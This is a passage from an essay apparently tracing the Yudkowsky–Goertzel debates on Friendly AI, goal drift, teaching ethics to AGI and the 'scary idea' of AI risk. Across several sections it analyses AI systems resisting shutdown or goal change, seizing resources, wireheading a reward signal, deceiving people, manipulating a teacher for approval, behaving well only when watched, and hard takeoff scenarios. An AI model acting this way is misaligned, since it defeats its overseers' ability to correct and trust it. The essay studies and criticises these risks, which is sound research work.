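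A young AI may not see why something is useful, but its programmers can tell it. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI at first gives only a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to make this claim 90% of the time if it is true and 0.01% of the time if it is false, so when they make it, the AI's confidence rises to 99.9%. The AI can then pursue curiosity as a means to Friendliness on their word, and later check the claim against its own experience.

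The programmers would also teach the AI what Friendliness consists of, by answering its questions about real and imaginary decisions and explaining their reasons. Yudkowsky's working assumption was that Friendliness centred on what individuals want. The AI should not cause unwanted pain, death or alteration, and should try to do something about these when it sees them. It should also try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

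Yudkowsky argued that this goal would survive self-modification because an AI that wants people to be well, and judges changes by its present goals, will reject a redesign that would stop it wanting this. Hall's algebra makes the same point, but Hall saw it as an obstacle to moral growth, while Yudkowsky wanted to make use of it.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat whatever its programmers wrote, even its own code, as evidence of what they thought its goals should be, so that it would not preserve their mistakes. If they wanted it to crave ice cream, writing the craving into the code should work no better than typing the suggestion at the console. The AI would eventually notice that it had no reason for the craving and drop it. By the same logic, if an accident deleted a feature that the AI understood and agreed with, the AI would rebuild it.

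Yudkowsky thought a young AI would also accept safeguards on this basis. It would recommend precautions for another new and untested AI, and since it had no bias in its own favour, it would recommend them for itself. One precaution was a readable log of the AI's thoughts, kept in storage it could not alter. If a later version went wrong and decided to hide something, the log would record the decision before the AI could act on it.

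This is a good argument against deliberate betrayal, because an AI that understood and wanted Friendliness would have no motive to give it up, but it is weaker against mistakes. Yudkowsky (2000) had already raised one difficulty in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*. The best way to do most tasks, such as playing chess, is much the same for a friendly AI and a hostile one, so he worried that the AI would learn a great deal about its subgoals while the supergoal remained "crystalline and brittle".

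### Small errors and shifting concepts

Goertzel's doubts were also about mistakes. In the draft he sent to the SL4 list in March 2002, he explained that Novamente's goals did not form a strict hierarchy, but that he could approximate Yudkowsky's design. Novamente stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links, so he could keep feeding activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to treat its other goals as subgoals of that one.

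Goertzel was not convinced that the goal would stay the same as the AI modified itself. An AI trying to remain Friendly might make a small error that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, and it would then use this poorer judgement to guide its next modification. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point, and he asked whether the errors would build up. If each redesign had a 1% chance of damaging the goal and nothing ever repaired the damage, the chance that the goal was still intact after 100 redesigns would be about 37%.

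The goal could also drift without any error. Goertzel held that every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to the others. An AI's idea of harm, for example, depends on its ideas of a person, an injury and consent. If the AI revises those ideas, its Friendliness node may look the same but lead to different actions. Goertzel considered adding a goal of never letting the concept of Friendliness change substantially, but he thought these dependencies would make that goal very hard to achieve.

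Errors build up when each photocopy is made from the last one, but not when every copy is made from the original. Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to keep returning to the original, which was what its programmers meant by Friendliness, by treating its current idea of Friendliness as fallible evidence of that meaning. This would answer Goertzel's worry about errors if the habit survived every redesign, but the habit is also part of the code that the AI rewrites. Goertzel tentatively suggested keeping the AI in regular contact with friendly people, since people who often talk to one another tend to keep the same meanings for their concepts. Like Yudkowsky, he relied on a standard outside the AI, and he said plainly that he could not show his would work.

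### The dual network

Goertzel set out an alternative two months later in "Thoughts on AI Morality", which grew partly out of discussions with Yudkowsky and with Peter Voss, a critic of Hall. Goertzel (2002) asked which moral systems are likely to survive among AGIs, and how people can build AGIs that will act on the one they prefer. He wanted to find values that both humans and AGIs could accept, because instilling a value that the AI will soon discard is of little use.

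Goertzel distinguished basic values, which are general, from the derived values that a culture or an individual builds on them. Nearly all people value human life, for example, but they draw different rules from it. Most Americans accepted capital punishment, while people in many other countries considered it barbaric. If human cultures differ this much despite shared biology, Goertzel argued, it would be foolish to expect an AGI to arrive at the specific rules of modern Western morality on its own. A value that is basic for humans might be derived for an AGI. An AGI that valued life in general might value human life only as one case of this, much as people value cows.

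The "dual network" was Goertzel's theory of how minds organise themselves, which he had developed in books during the 1990s. In this theory, a mind combines a hierarchy with a web of connections running in other directions. More abstract concepts are higher in the hierarchy, and the part of the mind that deals with a general concept usually has a good deal of control over the parts that deal with its special cases. Goertzel believed that many kinds of complex systems tend to settle into this form.

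On this theory, Yudkowsky's design has the hierarchy backwards, because it puts kindness to humans, which Goertzel considered a concrete value, at the top and derives more general values from it. Goertzel expected self-modification to move the AI's values into the dual-network form before long and to overturn the original hierarchy in the process. He also thought a radically nonhuman mind would find it unnatural to value kindness to humans above everything else.

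Goertzel wanted more abstract values at the top, and divided his candidates into "Easy" and "Hard". The Easy values, which programmers can define mathematically from the start, include creating new patterns, maintaining diversity, preserving patterns that have proved valuable, and keeping oneself healthy. The Hard ones, such as valuing life and the happiness of others, require concepts that he thought an AI could learn only from experience. He expected the Easy values to drift least, the Hard ones more, a narrower value such as "be good to humans" more still, and a specific rule about abortion most of all.

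In Novamente, Goertzel connected the Easy values directly to a "PleasureNode", which worked roughly like the brain's pleasure signals. Teachers would instil the Hard values by raising the system's pleasure when it was among living beings or happy people. Novamente did not yet have the vision and hearing to recognise either, and he had put off that work for at least a couple of years.

Goertzel had some practical experience with one of the Easy values, an AI's own health. He thought that, in theory, an AI could look after itself because it was useful to others, much as Yudkowsky proposed. But he and his colleagues found that their early prototypes needed health as a goal in its own right. A primitive system has to know immediately that using up all its memory is bad, without working out why this would be bad for others. This is the only experimental result in the exchange, but it is weak evidence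 against Yudkowsky's proposal, because programmers could tell the AI that running out of memory would make it less able to help people. The AI would then avoid doing so from the start, without valuing its health for its own sake. Goertzel also thought designers might be able to remove the health goal once the AI matured.

Goertzel's examples from human life do not fit his theory well. He believed that people value human life much more strongly than life in general, and he suggested that protecting children may be a basic human value. Both values are fairly concrete, and evolution has long kept them near the top of human motivation. The examples show that a mind can be organised around a concrete value, though they don't show that such a value would survive in an AI, because humans cannot rewrite their own brains.

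### How each AI would value a human life

Yudkowsky's AI would begin with a rough idea of Friendliness and ask its programmers about particular cases, such as killing a hospital patient who wants to live. They would tell it that this is wrong, but perhaps that a doctor may give a lethal injection to a dying patient who has clearly asked for it. From many such answers, and the reasons behind them, the AI would learn to value a person's life because that person wants to live. This value would be part of its idea of Friendliness and would not need to serve any further goal. Before redesigning itself, the AI would check whether the change made people more likely to die against their will.

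The AI would not trade the patient's life for some other goal, since it has no goal independent of Friendliness. But it could misunderstand what it is protecting. A redesign might make it slightly worse at telling what people want, so that it starts to take silence as consent. The next version would then check its own changes by this looser standard. To recover, it would still have to care what its programmers originally meant and have some way to find out.

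Goertzel's AI would begin by taking pleasure in diversity and new patterns, and would not know what a patient is. As its senses improved, it would learn to recognise living things and signs of happiness, and its teachers would reward it when these were present. If the training worked, it would come to value life and happiness in general, and would protect the patient because the patient was alive and could be happy.

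Goertzel acknowledged that this value could also drift. But the patient could lose protection even if every value above it stayed the same. Goertzel asked why an AGI should value us if it could create creatures of our complexity almost effortlessly. An AI that wants life, happiness and diversity might get more of all three by replacing people with something else. Abstract values may be easier to preserve partly because many worlds satisfy them, including worlds without people.

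In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) came close to conceding this. He considered a principle of maximising happiness and the growth of patterns in the universe, but admitted that humanity would not be very likely to survive under it. He then added choice as a third value.

The PleasureNode is another weakness. Goertzel described Novamente's simplest goal as increasing this node's satisfaction, and teachers rewarded the system through it. If the system could rewrite its own code, setting the node directly to its maximum might be easier than protecting anybody. Yudkowsky's AI was at least designed to pursue results in the world rather than an internal signal, although it still had to judge those results by its own model of the world.

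### The replies on SL4

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, objected that Goertzel had confused two kinds of hierarchy. Categories run from specific to general, as from spaniels to dogs to animals, while goals run from means to ends. Opening a car door is a step toward driving to work, but it is not a kind of driving to work. A concept's place among categories therefore does not tell us where it belongs among an AI's goals.

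The objection is right, though Goertzel had not simply overlooked the difference. He had hypothesized that control in a mind roughly follows abstraction. His whole case against placing Friendliness at the top depends on this being true of goals, but he gave no independent evidence that it is.

Yudkowsky added that goals usually involve categories between the very abstract and the very concrete, which psychologists call "basic-level" categories. "Chair" is one, because we can picture a chair and we sit in most chairs the same way, whereas we cannot picture furniture in general. He thought much of Friendliness was at this level for humans, and that an AI might come to see it the same way, partly with its programmers' help. The second claim is less convincing, since he explained our basic-level categories partly by our evolution, which an AI would not share. But he thought even a very abstract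 Friendliness could be stable if the AI could connect it to concrete cases and kept getting feedback, perhaps just from a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

Goertzel also had a more general objection that did not depend on the dual network. In an exchange a few days earlier, he had argued that nobody can reliably predict from first principles whether a complex system will be stable. People had made plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. Goertzel expected the real study of goal stability to begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

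Yudkowsky replied that weather was the wrong comparison because a Friendly AI would be a mind making choices. He argued that anyone who saw its self-improvement as random drift would miss the forces that made it more than that, and so could not build one. He is right that a self-correcting system can be much easier to predict than its parts. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature even though nobody can forecast the path of every air current. However, an AI that rewrites its goals can also change what it corrects toward. To answer Goertzel, Yudkowsky needed to show that the AI's corrections would outpace its errors, and pointing out that it was intelligent was not enough.

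But Goertzel's argument also counts against his own proposal. If nobody can predict the stability of a goal system from first principles, he could not know that abstract values would last longer than kindness to humans, or that putting Friendliness at the top was, as he wrote, "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval" later. He acknowledged much of this, calling his views speculation and saying that no existing theory could settle how likely Yudkowsky's AI was to lose its Friendliness. He guessed that the probability was extremely high, and thought Yudkowsky guessed it was fairly low.

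Yudkowsky had a sound argument that an AI which correctly understood Friendliness would not knowingly abandon it, and Goertzel had shown that this does not rule out losing it by accident. Neither had evidence of how often such accidents would happen or how many of them an AI would repair. In a paper on "goal drift", Goertzel (2008) tried to treat the problem mathematically but warned readers not to mistake his equations for proof. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looked for a way to let an AGI change as its earlier versions could not foresee while preserving certain "critical invariants".

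## Goertzel's plan for teaching ethics to AGI

To learn whether a self-modifying AI would keep its values, Goertzel wanted to build moderately intelligent AIs, raise them among people, and study their morals along with their minds. He developed this idea into a plan between 2004 and 2012, partly with his Novamente colleagues Stephan Vladimir Bugaj and Joel Pitt.

### Joy, growth and freedom

In his 2004 essay, Goertzel arrived at his basic values by looking for what could go wrong with simpler ones. An AI that valued only happiness might turn the universe into a single wave of endless pleasure, leaving no minds we would recognise. He therefore added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He also added choice, including the freedom to choose unhappiness or stagnation, because humanity might not survive an AI that valued only happiness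 and growth.

The three values can conflict, so the AI has to weigh them. When two beings want incompatible things, the one whose choice would bring more happiness and growth prevails under Goertzel's rule. If a family wants to keep its farm and a superhuman AI wants the land for computers that would run a million contented minds, the family loses. Goertzel considered putting choice first and using the other values only to settle conflicts, but the family would still lose, because this is a conflict. He disliked that version because everyone might retreat into private video games and stay there, unhappy, forever.

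Goertzel left compassion off the list because he expected it to follow from the rest, since being good to others is usually an effective way to get them to contribute to joy and growth. Like Hall's argument from trade, this gives an AI little reason to be kind to those with little to contribute.

Goertzel later called the values joy, growth and freedom. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) summarises his 2006 version as an AI that promotes individual and collective *human* joy and growth while respecting human choice. The word "human" would probably save the farm, but it also makes the values less abstract, and Goertzel had argued that abstract values would last longest in a self-modifying AI. *What Is Cosmism?* advocates joy, growth and freedom "for oneself and all beings", so he did not settle on the narrower version.

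Yudkowsky warned in *Dreams of Friendliness* that strongly optimising for only some humane values does not imply a good outcome overall. Goertzel's reasoning illustrates this, because he had to repair his list twice. The list omits honesty, for example, and an AI might find that people are happier, and choose more contentedly, when it deceives them.

Goertzel thought a "baby" AI could not learn from highly abstract principles alone, so its teachers would also instruct it in a specific ethical system, set an example and scold it when it behaved badly. Unlike parents, they would spend much of their time studying and modifying its brain.

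Goertzel also wanted to build values such as growth and joy into the AI's smallest processes. For instance, the part of Novamente that formed new concepts would earn a reward for concepts that contained new patterns or that the system felt good thinking about. This is a clever way to make those values hard to remove, but it rewards the AI's own joy, so an AI could become very good at pleasing itself without caring whether anyone else was happy.

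### Five imperatives for teachers and pupils

In 2007, Goertzel turned to the question of how people and early AGIs should treat each other. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, started from the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would like them to treat us. They valued it because it applies in both directions. Asimov's laws do not, and they thought his Second Law, which makes robots obey human orders, amounted to slavery. They proposed five imperatives for humans and AGIs alike:

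1. Imitability: act in a way you would be glad to see others copy in a comparable situation. This needs some common sense. Parents change a baby's nappy without wanting the baby to do the same for them, but they may hope for similar care when they are old and helpless.
2. Comprehensibility: act so that others can understand your principles. A robot that takes a drunk owner's car keys should make it clear that it is worried about the drive. This too has limits, since it would be wrong to treat a two-year-old or a dog only according to principles they could understand.
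3. Experiential groundedness: do not expect an agent to follow a principle until it has seen many examples of it. An AGI that has never watched anyone keep an inconvenient promise will have a poor idea of what promising involves.
4. The categorical imperative, from the philosopher Immanuel Kant: act on principles that you would be happy to see become universal laws. Someone about to lie their way out of trouble should ask whether they would accept everybody doing so.
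5. Logical coherence: hold principles that fit together. "Always obey your teacher" and "never deceive anyone" come apart the first time a teacher orders a lie.

Bugaj and Goertzel did not think anyone could satisfy all five imperatives at once. They thought an agent has to balance them differently in different situations, and they gave no formula for doing so.

More seriously, the imperatives put few limits on what an agent may want. An AGI that wanted to cover the Earth with computers could be glad to see others copy it, explain its principle clearly, will that principle as a universal law and hold it consistently. Only the third imperative would rule this out, and only if nobody had shown the AGI examples of such behaviour. Most of the moral content therefore has to come from the examples the AGI sees.

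Bugaj and Goertzel expected early AGIs to learn largely by imitation, as Novamente's systems did, and worried that they would pick up greed, cliquishness and hypocrisy from their teachers as readily as good manners. They therefore wanted teachers to follow their own principles in front of the AGI and to choose lessons that mattered in its life. They also wanted the AGI to reason about what others think and feel, and to make real decisions for which its teachers would reward or reproach it.

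They did not believe a rulebook could replace this upbringing. Even a careful rule about protecting the greatest number of people can be abused, because those who commit genocide claim to be improving humanity. An AGI would need a network of considerations and enough shared experience with humans to know when each one applies.

Bugaj and Goertzel also feared that an AGI whose makers restricted its growth might rebel like a teenager with oppressive parents. In 2001, Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea of AI rebellion as anthropomorphic. His objection is strong if the machine is built from scratch, since it then has no reason to resent orders unless someone gives it one, but weaker if the machine learns by copying people, who do resent orders.

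Still, the Golden Rule works best between similar minds. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for AGI*, accept that the ethics we apply to humans should also cover human-level AIs whose goals and mental architecture resemble ours, but add that some of the usual considerations may fail for deeply inhuman AIs. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, a published response to Goertzel and Pitt, thinks the rule often fails even between humans. His example is nineteenth-century missionaries, who gave others what they would have wanted themselves. Cox prefers a "Rainbow Rule", which is to treat others as they would have us treat them, and he thinks the best way to find out what they want is to ask. When their wishes conflict, he wants an AGI to negotiate and look for solutions that suit everyone.

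This is better advice for dealing with strangers, but it assumes that the AGI already cares about reaching agreement. Cox acknowledges the problem with an example from ancient Greece. The Athenians demanded total surrender in their negotiations with the weakly defended people of Melos, on the grounds that the strong take what they can.

### Stages of ethical development

If an AGI learns morals through experience, its teachers need to know what it is ready to learn. Goertzel and Bugaj offered a theory of this readiness in 2008, at the AGI-08 workshop that followed the Memphis conference. The programme also lists Omohundro's talk on AI drives and one by Hall called "Engineering Utopia".

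They borrowed from four psychologists. Jean Piaget had described how children progress from reasoning about concrete things to reasoning abstractly. William Perry had studied how students stop expecting every question to have one right answer and learn to weigh competing views. Lawrence Kohlberg had traced the growth of reasoning about justice, while Carol Gilligan had stressed empathy and personal relationships. Goertzel and Bugaj held that a mature agent must combine justice with empathy. Goertzel and Pitt reprint the four stages:

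| Stage | Kind of thinking | What the system does or must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | Shows some empathy, but no consistent concern for others' rights, intentions or feelings |
| Conventional | Concrete | Apply a common-sense Golden Rule, compare its conduct with that of others, guess what others think, and understand fairness and law |
| Mature | Formal, or abstract | Make its principles consistent, use reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar minds, decide when to act on empathy, and correct its theories by experience |
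| Enlightened | Reflexive, or able to examine itself | Doubt its own moral intuitions, judge each case without claiming certainty, revise its deepest beliefs, and care about all sentient beings |

At the first stage, a game character that finds a ball another player has left behind may keep it or return it, depending on what catches its attention. At the second, it would return the ball because it would want its own back and because that is the rule. At the third, it can work out that a very different sort of player might be attached to something the character finds worthless, and it would leave that thing alone too. At the fourth, it might question the rules of ownership and break one it judged unjust.

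The order makes sense for teaching, since a lecture on justice will mean little to a system that has never had to share. But the psychologists studied humans, who are born with at least some capacity for sympathy. Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals. If he is right, a system could acquire every kind of thinking in the table and use it all for something other than ethics. Goertzel and Bugaj can accept this, because they treat each kind of thinking as necessary but not sufficient for its stage. They would then need something else to move the system from one stage to the next.

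Cox raises a different problem with Kohlberg, who assessed people's moral development by giving them dilemmas. A test built on forced choices discourages people from looking for other options, a habit Cox thinks teachers should encourage. In a Harvard class, for example, the philosopher Michael Sandel asked students whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to provide organs for four dying ones. One student suggested using the organs of one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three, and Sandel observed that this spoiled the example.

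The last stage is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Goertzel's plan. An enlightened agent is open to changing its deepest ethical beliefs, but his 2012 proposals call for stable top-level goals. An AGI that reached this stage might therefore discard what its teachers had taught it.

### Measures for the system itself

Goertzel and Pitt did not believe anyone could guarantee the behaviour of minds far more capable than their own. They proposed nine measures to make a good outcome more likely, using OpenCog as their example.

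They drew on both fields that interested Goertzel. They took their goal of Friendliness from Yudkowsky. They also adopted the argument of the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that human values are too complex for a compact set of logical rules, so designers should combine programmed principles with learning. They cited Ronald Arkin's work on military robots as an attempt to write down such rules for near-term use. Arkin's paper on governing lethal behaviour appears in *AGI 2008* (2008), the proceedings of the Memphis conference.

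The first measure is to give an AGI the full range of abilities humans use in moral judgment. Goertzel and Pitt linked these to six kinds of memory. If the game character saw one player take another's tools, it could recall similar incidents (episodic memory), respond to the victim's distress (sensorimotor) and reason from a principle about theft (declarative). It would also need habits of helping (procedural), a tendency to notice that something was wrong (attentional), and the ability to ask whether its own aims justified joining in (intentional).

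These abilities go beyond EthEl's single rule for weighing three duties. But they are abilities for understanding ethics, and a clever torturer has most of them. The motive to act ethically has to come from the goal system, which the third measure covers.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have one or more explicit top goals, with a large share of its activity serving goals derived from them. Humans, by contrast, often drop goals, pursue conflicting ones or misjudge which ones they are pursuing. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a more human-like design has a track record of at least moderately ethical behaviour, but argued that humans often abuse power and that much human empathy begins in physical contact with parents, which an AGI would not have anyway.

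This moved Goertzel closer to Yudkowsky, though he still wanted room for spontaneous activity. In 2007, he and Bugaj had doubted that a single "be nice" supergoal would withstand an advanced mind's analysis. To make the top goals resist removal, he and Pitt suggested embedding them in a network of related concepts, so that a system that lost one of these goals might still behave much as if it had kept it. But in 2002, Goertzel had argued that a goal in this kind of network could change its meaning as the concepts around it changed. Both may be true, in which case the network protects a goal from deletion but doesn't stop its meaning from drifting.

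OpenCog's existing goals were much further from Friendliness. Its virtual characters sought energy, certainty and the company of others, and Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen these goals to make the system friendly. They cited Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals are. Making energy a goal in its own right adds to this tendency, though they acknowledged that socially responsible goals would have to temper it.

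### Upbringing, and the pupil who learns to please

The second measure is rich moral instruction suited to the AGI's stage of development. Human players would act as teachers in a shared virtual world, using stories, demonstrations, pointing and explanation as well as rewards. The AGI would watch how they treated one another and could ask why if a teacher broke one of their own rules. It would have lessons in several game worlds and robot bodies so that it could work out what they had in common.

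The worst danger in Goertzel and Pitt's plan arises because OpenCog's goal system would at first incline it to seek the teacher's approval. A pupil that has come to care about other players and one that still cares only about approval would both share their tools, apologise and explain why stealing is wrong, so the teacher would reward them equally. Their behaviour would differ only when the teacher is absent, mistaken or easy to fool. A very capable approval-seeker might even find that manipulating its teacher wins more approval than behaving well.

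More lessons of the same kind would not distinguish these two pupils. Bugaj and Goertzel's main precaution against a hard takeoff was to train the AGI first with its intelligence capped. The same problem limits what they could learn from this. A capped AGI may behave well because it cannot get away with behaving badly.

Goertzel's best defence is his 2004 proposal to examine the AGI's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Its success depends on how well the builders can interpret what they find. He and Pitt also expected the AGI to become sensitive to others' feelings by activating its own representations of their emotional states. That would help it notice suffering but would not ensure that it acted ethically, since con artists also notice people's feelings.

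An AGI could also be sincere and still have learned the wrong thing. The draft essay *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a reply to Goertzel, argues that an AGI will have trouble forming a model of the world like ours. It might come away from the same lessons on harm with an idea of harm that matches its teachers' only in the game.

Cox asks whether an AGI that favours humans will do so out of partisanship or because it wants to promote the good. A partisan AGI might side with us when we are in the wrong, while one devoted to the good might conclude that we are an obstacle to it. Goertzel's different versions of joy, growth and freedom do not answer this question.

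The fourth measure is to keep the early rounds of self-improvement fairly slow, with humans and other AGIs closely involved. Goertzel and Pitt noted that this is almost the opposite of "boxing" an AGI, or confining it with very little outside contact. They thought an AGI would need a strong built-in motive to consult others before changing itself, and admitted that consultation would slow it down. That would give an AGI eager to improve a reason to weaken the motive, and a rival project a reason to leave it out. Consultation also becomes less useful as the proposed changes become harder for people to understand.

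### A society for AGIs

Three further measures concern the people and systems an AGI interacts with. The fifth measure overall is to connect it to the "Global Brain", the system formed by people, computers and the internet. Large numbers of players could train an AGI at once, and online tools could gather people's values for its top goals. Goertzel and Pitt pointed to the New Zealand police, who in 2007 let the public help draft a new policing law on a wiki.

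They suggested giving more weight to moral feedback from popular players, with popularity measured, for example, by how often others sought them out, but warned that this was only a starting point. This approach is risky because charming people are not always good, and a coordinated group could make its members look popular.

Goertzel and Pitt knew that the internet also encourages quick insults and sorts people into like-minded groups. So their sixth measure was to build technology for long, serious discussions between people with opposing views. They modelled this on a method that had helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents explored possible futures together in detail. The result would be a "blend" of values that each side could recognise as partly its own, which Goertzel called coherent blended volition.

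Going from a room of negotiators to all of humanity would be a large step, and Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the technology would have to be ready before the first powerful AGIs. They suggested that an AGI might moderate the discussions. This is circular if the discussions are supposed to determine the AGI's values, because a moderator who summarises everyone's views has great influence over the outcome.

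The seventh measure, which draws on another argument of Omohundro's, is to create a community of AGIs with similar power and ethics. If one member went wrong, the others could correct it. To do so, they would have to understand one another's thoughts, so Goertzel and Pitt favoured designs that store much of their knowledge explicitly. A planned system called Psynese would translate thoughts between copies of OpenCog, but nobody had implemented it yet.

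They acknowledged that a community offers no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff, although the others might stop it if they reacted in time. They said less about the possibility that all the members share a flaw. AGIs with the same design and teachers would probably make similar mistakes and so fail to notice them in one another. Like Hall's society of honest machines, the community protects its members' shared values, so it keeps people safe only if those values include concern for people.

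### Why Goertzel and Pitt wanted to start soon

The last two measures concern the pace of research. The eighth is to develop AGI and the theory of its ethics together, with time to revise both after each advance. Goertzel and Pitt thought an "AGI Nanny" with powers of surveillance might enforce this pace, but they also looked for a less drastic way to do so.

Their ninth measure was to develop advanced AGI sooner. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas will produce working systems faster in ten years than now. Researchers who start early will have to work slowly, which leaves time to work out the ethics alongside the technology. If they wait, someone careless may build AGI quickly with much better equipment.

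The argument is plausible, but early work also brings powerful AGI closer, and published code gives careless teams a head start. Goertzel and his colleagues acknowledged that AGI ethics attracted little money or attention at the time. They expected both to increase once AGI became more impressive, but if ethics did not catch up, starting early would widen the gap between ethics and AGI's capabilities.

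They also preferred to work in the open, though they called this an unproven intuition. They distrusted elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even saintly ones. A secret group can lose control of its work to an outside force, a corrupt leader or a defector, and it has fewer people to find its mistakes. The Singularity Institute had come to prefer closed development. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson was also sceptical that a small, secretive team could constrain a superhuman AI, but he also doubted that a single unnoticed machine would take over the world.

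One objection to an open AGI is that terrorists could copy it. Goertzel and Pitt replied that much dangerous knowledge is already public, and that terrorists make little use of it because they rarely have the skill to turn it into working technology. This reply is much less reassuring about AGI than about bomb designs, because a working AGI could supply the missing skill. Openness makes errors easier to find, but developers cannot recall copies that others have already made.

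### The case against a ban

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were unlikely to stop AGI research, either before or after an "AGI Sputnik" moment. They used this term for an achievement that makes the public and policymakers think useful human-level AGI is close.

They argued that a government trying to ban AGI before such a moment would be unable to define what it was banning. Researchers had no clear test for separating narrow AI from early AGI, and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on one. They also argued that narrow AI was too valuable to give up, and could not imagine the US government forcing people back to the search engines of 1997, taking planning software away from the army or setting an IQ limit for characters in video games. A country that slowed down would also encourage its competitors to speed up.

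After a Sputnik moment, everyone would see both the danger and the benefits of AGI, so some countries would go ahead while others were still negotiating. An AGI project is also much easier to hide than a nuclear test, which can be detected from abroad. Goertzel and Pitt feared that a treaty with widespread cheating would be worse than none, because it would move the work from cooperating countries to rogue states that cared less about ethics. They allowed one exception, that diplomats might have time to agree on controls if progress stalled after the breakthrough.

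These are good reasons to doubt that a complete and lasting ban would work. They count less against limited controls, which don't have to define intelligence. Governments could have kept track of the ten or so supercomputers that Hall thought powerful enough in 2007, at least until hardware became cheaper. People would eventually get around such controls, but even a few years' delay could give researchers some of the time that Goertzel and Pitt wanted for ethics to keep pace with AGI.

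## The dispute over the Singularity Institute's "scary idea"

Goertzel's plan assumed that people could safely build early AGIs and learn from them. Many people around the Singularity Institute disagreed, because they expected an advanced AGI to kill everybody unless its design was provably safe. Goertzel attacked this "scary idea" in 2010 and was still arguing against it fifteen years later.

### The Institute's case

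The Institute's researchers thought people imagine other intelligences as too much like themselves. They believed that human minds, which all run on nearly the same kind of brain, are a tiny part of a huge space of possible minds, and that most of the others would have no interest in people. According to Goertzel, the Institute's Anna Salamon put the odds that a random mind would be friendly to humans at effectively zero.

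They also thought that getting an AI's values nearly right would not be enough, because human value is fragile and leaving out a single value could ruin the future. Yudkowsky's example was an AI with every human value except boredom, which might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser added that people are still confused about what they want. He concluded that a superhuman AGI would "almost certainly" work toward something else.

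Omohundro's "basic AI drives" explain why such an AI would be dangerous and not merely useless. He imagined a robot built only to win at chess. It cannot win while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It will play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to take some. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, as in Hall's algebra. Nobody has to program these aims, because a good planner will adopt them in pursuit of almost any goal. Muehlhauser thought fixed rules against them would fail, since a superhuman AGI would look for a way around any rule that hindered its plans.

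The last part of the case is the hard takeoff, which would leave an AI's makers no time to notice and correct a mistake. A reader of the Muehlhauser and Goertzel dialogue described how the parts fit together. During the takeoff, the AI would come to understand its own workings and make its goals permanent. Unless those goals already included everything that matters to people, it would then use enormous power to bring about something horrible.

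### Goertzel's post of October 2010

Goertzel wrote his reply after an argument on his blog. He had described his latest work on OpenCog, and supporters of the Institute commented that they hoped the project would fail before it killed everyone. One told him that going ahead without being completely certain it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Other readers then asked him to explain his view of the Institute's position.

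In his post of 29 October, which IEET republished, Goertzel described the scary idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI carried significant risks and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, and denied only that this outcome was likely. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI could also wipe out humanity.

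Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the claim, so he constructed one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon diverge into something with little respect for them.
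3. An AGI that reaches a certain level of intelligence is fairly likely to undergo a hard takeoff, which people would have little hope of stopping.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel accepted that the "scary idea" followed from its premises, but he did not accept the premises. His list of the premises leaves out Omohundro's drives, which he and Muehlhauser later argued about.

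Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible but unproven. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage an AI from crushing other minds, though he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. His post was discussed on LessWrong, a rationality site where many of the Institute's supporters gathered. One participant went further than Goertzel, arguing that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AI that destroyed people would forgo endless opportunities for mutual gain. When another asked how much empathy he had for an E. coli bacterium, he answered "zero", because he could not cooperate with bacteria for mutual gain. His argument therefore has the same weakness as Hall's argument from trade, since a superintelligence might gain as little from cooperating with people.

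In reply to the argument that human values are fragile, Goertzel said that they have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and will keep changing alongside technology. He considered them fairly robust. A LessWrong participant objected that he had missed the main danger, which was that programmers would underestimate how complex human values are and settle for a crude substitute that could be wrong from the start. I think the objection succeeds against Goertzel's historical evidence, since all those changes took place in creatures with human brains. But it does not show how accurate a copy of human values has to be, and on that question the Institute had thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's, but no measurements.

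Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate its odds with any confidence. He considered one very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual, which would give people some warning and early systems to study.

Goertzel had no strong view about whether a hard takeoff would go well if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but was not provably so. He expected the odds to depend on features of the AGI that researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems. His answer was honest but uncomfortable, because it meant he did not know whether the AGI he was working toward would be deadly in a hard takeoff.

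### Possible, likely and worth the wait

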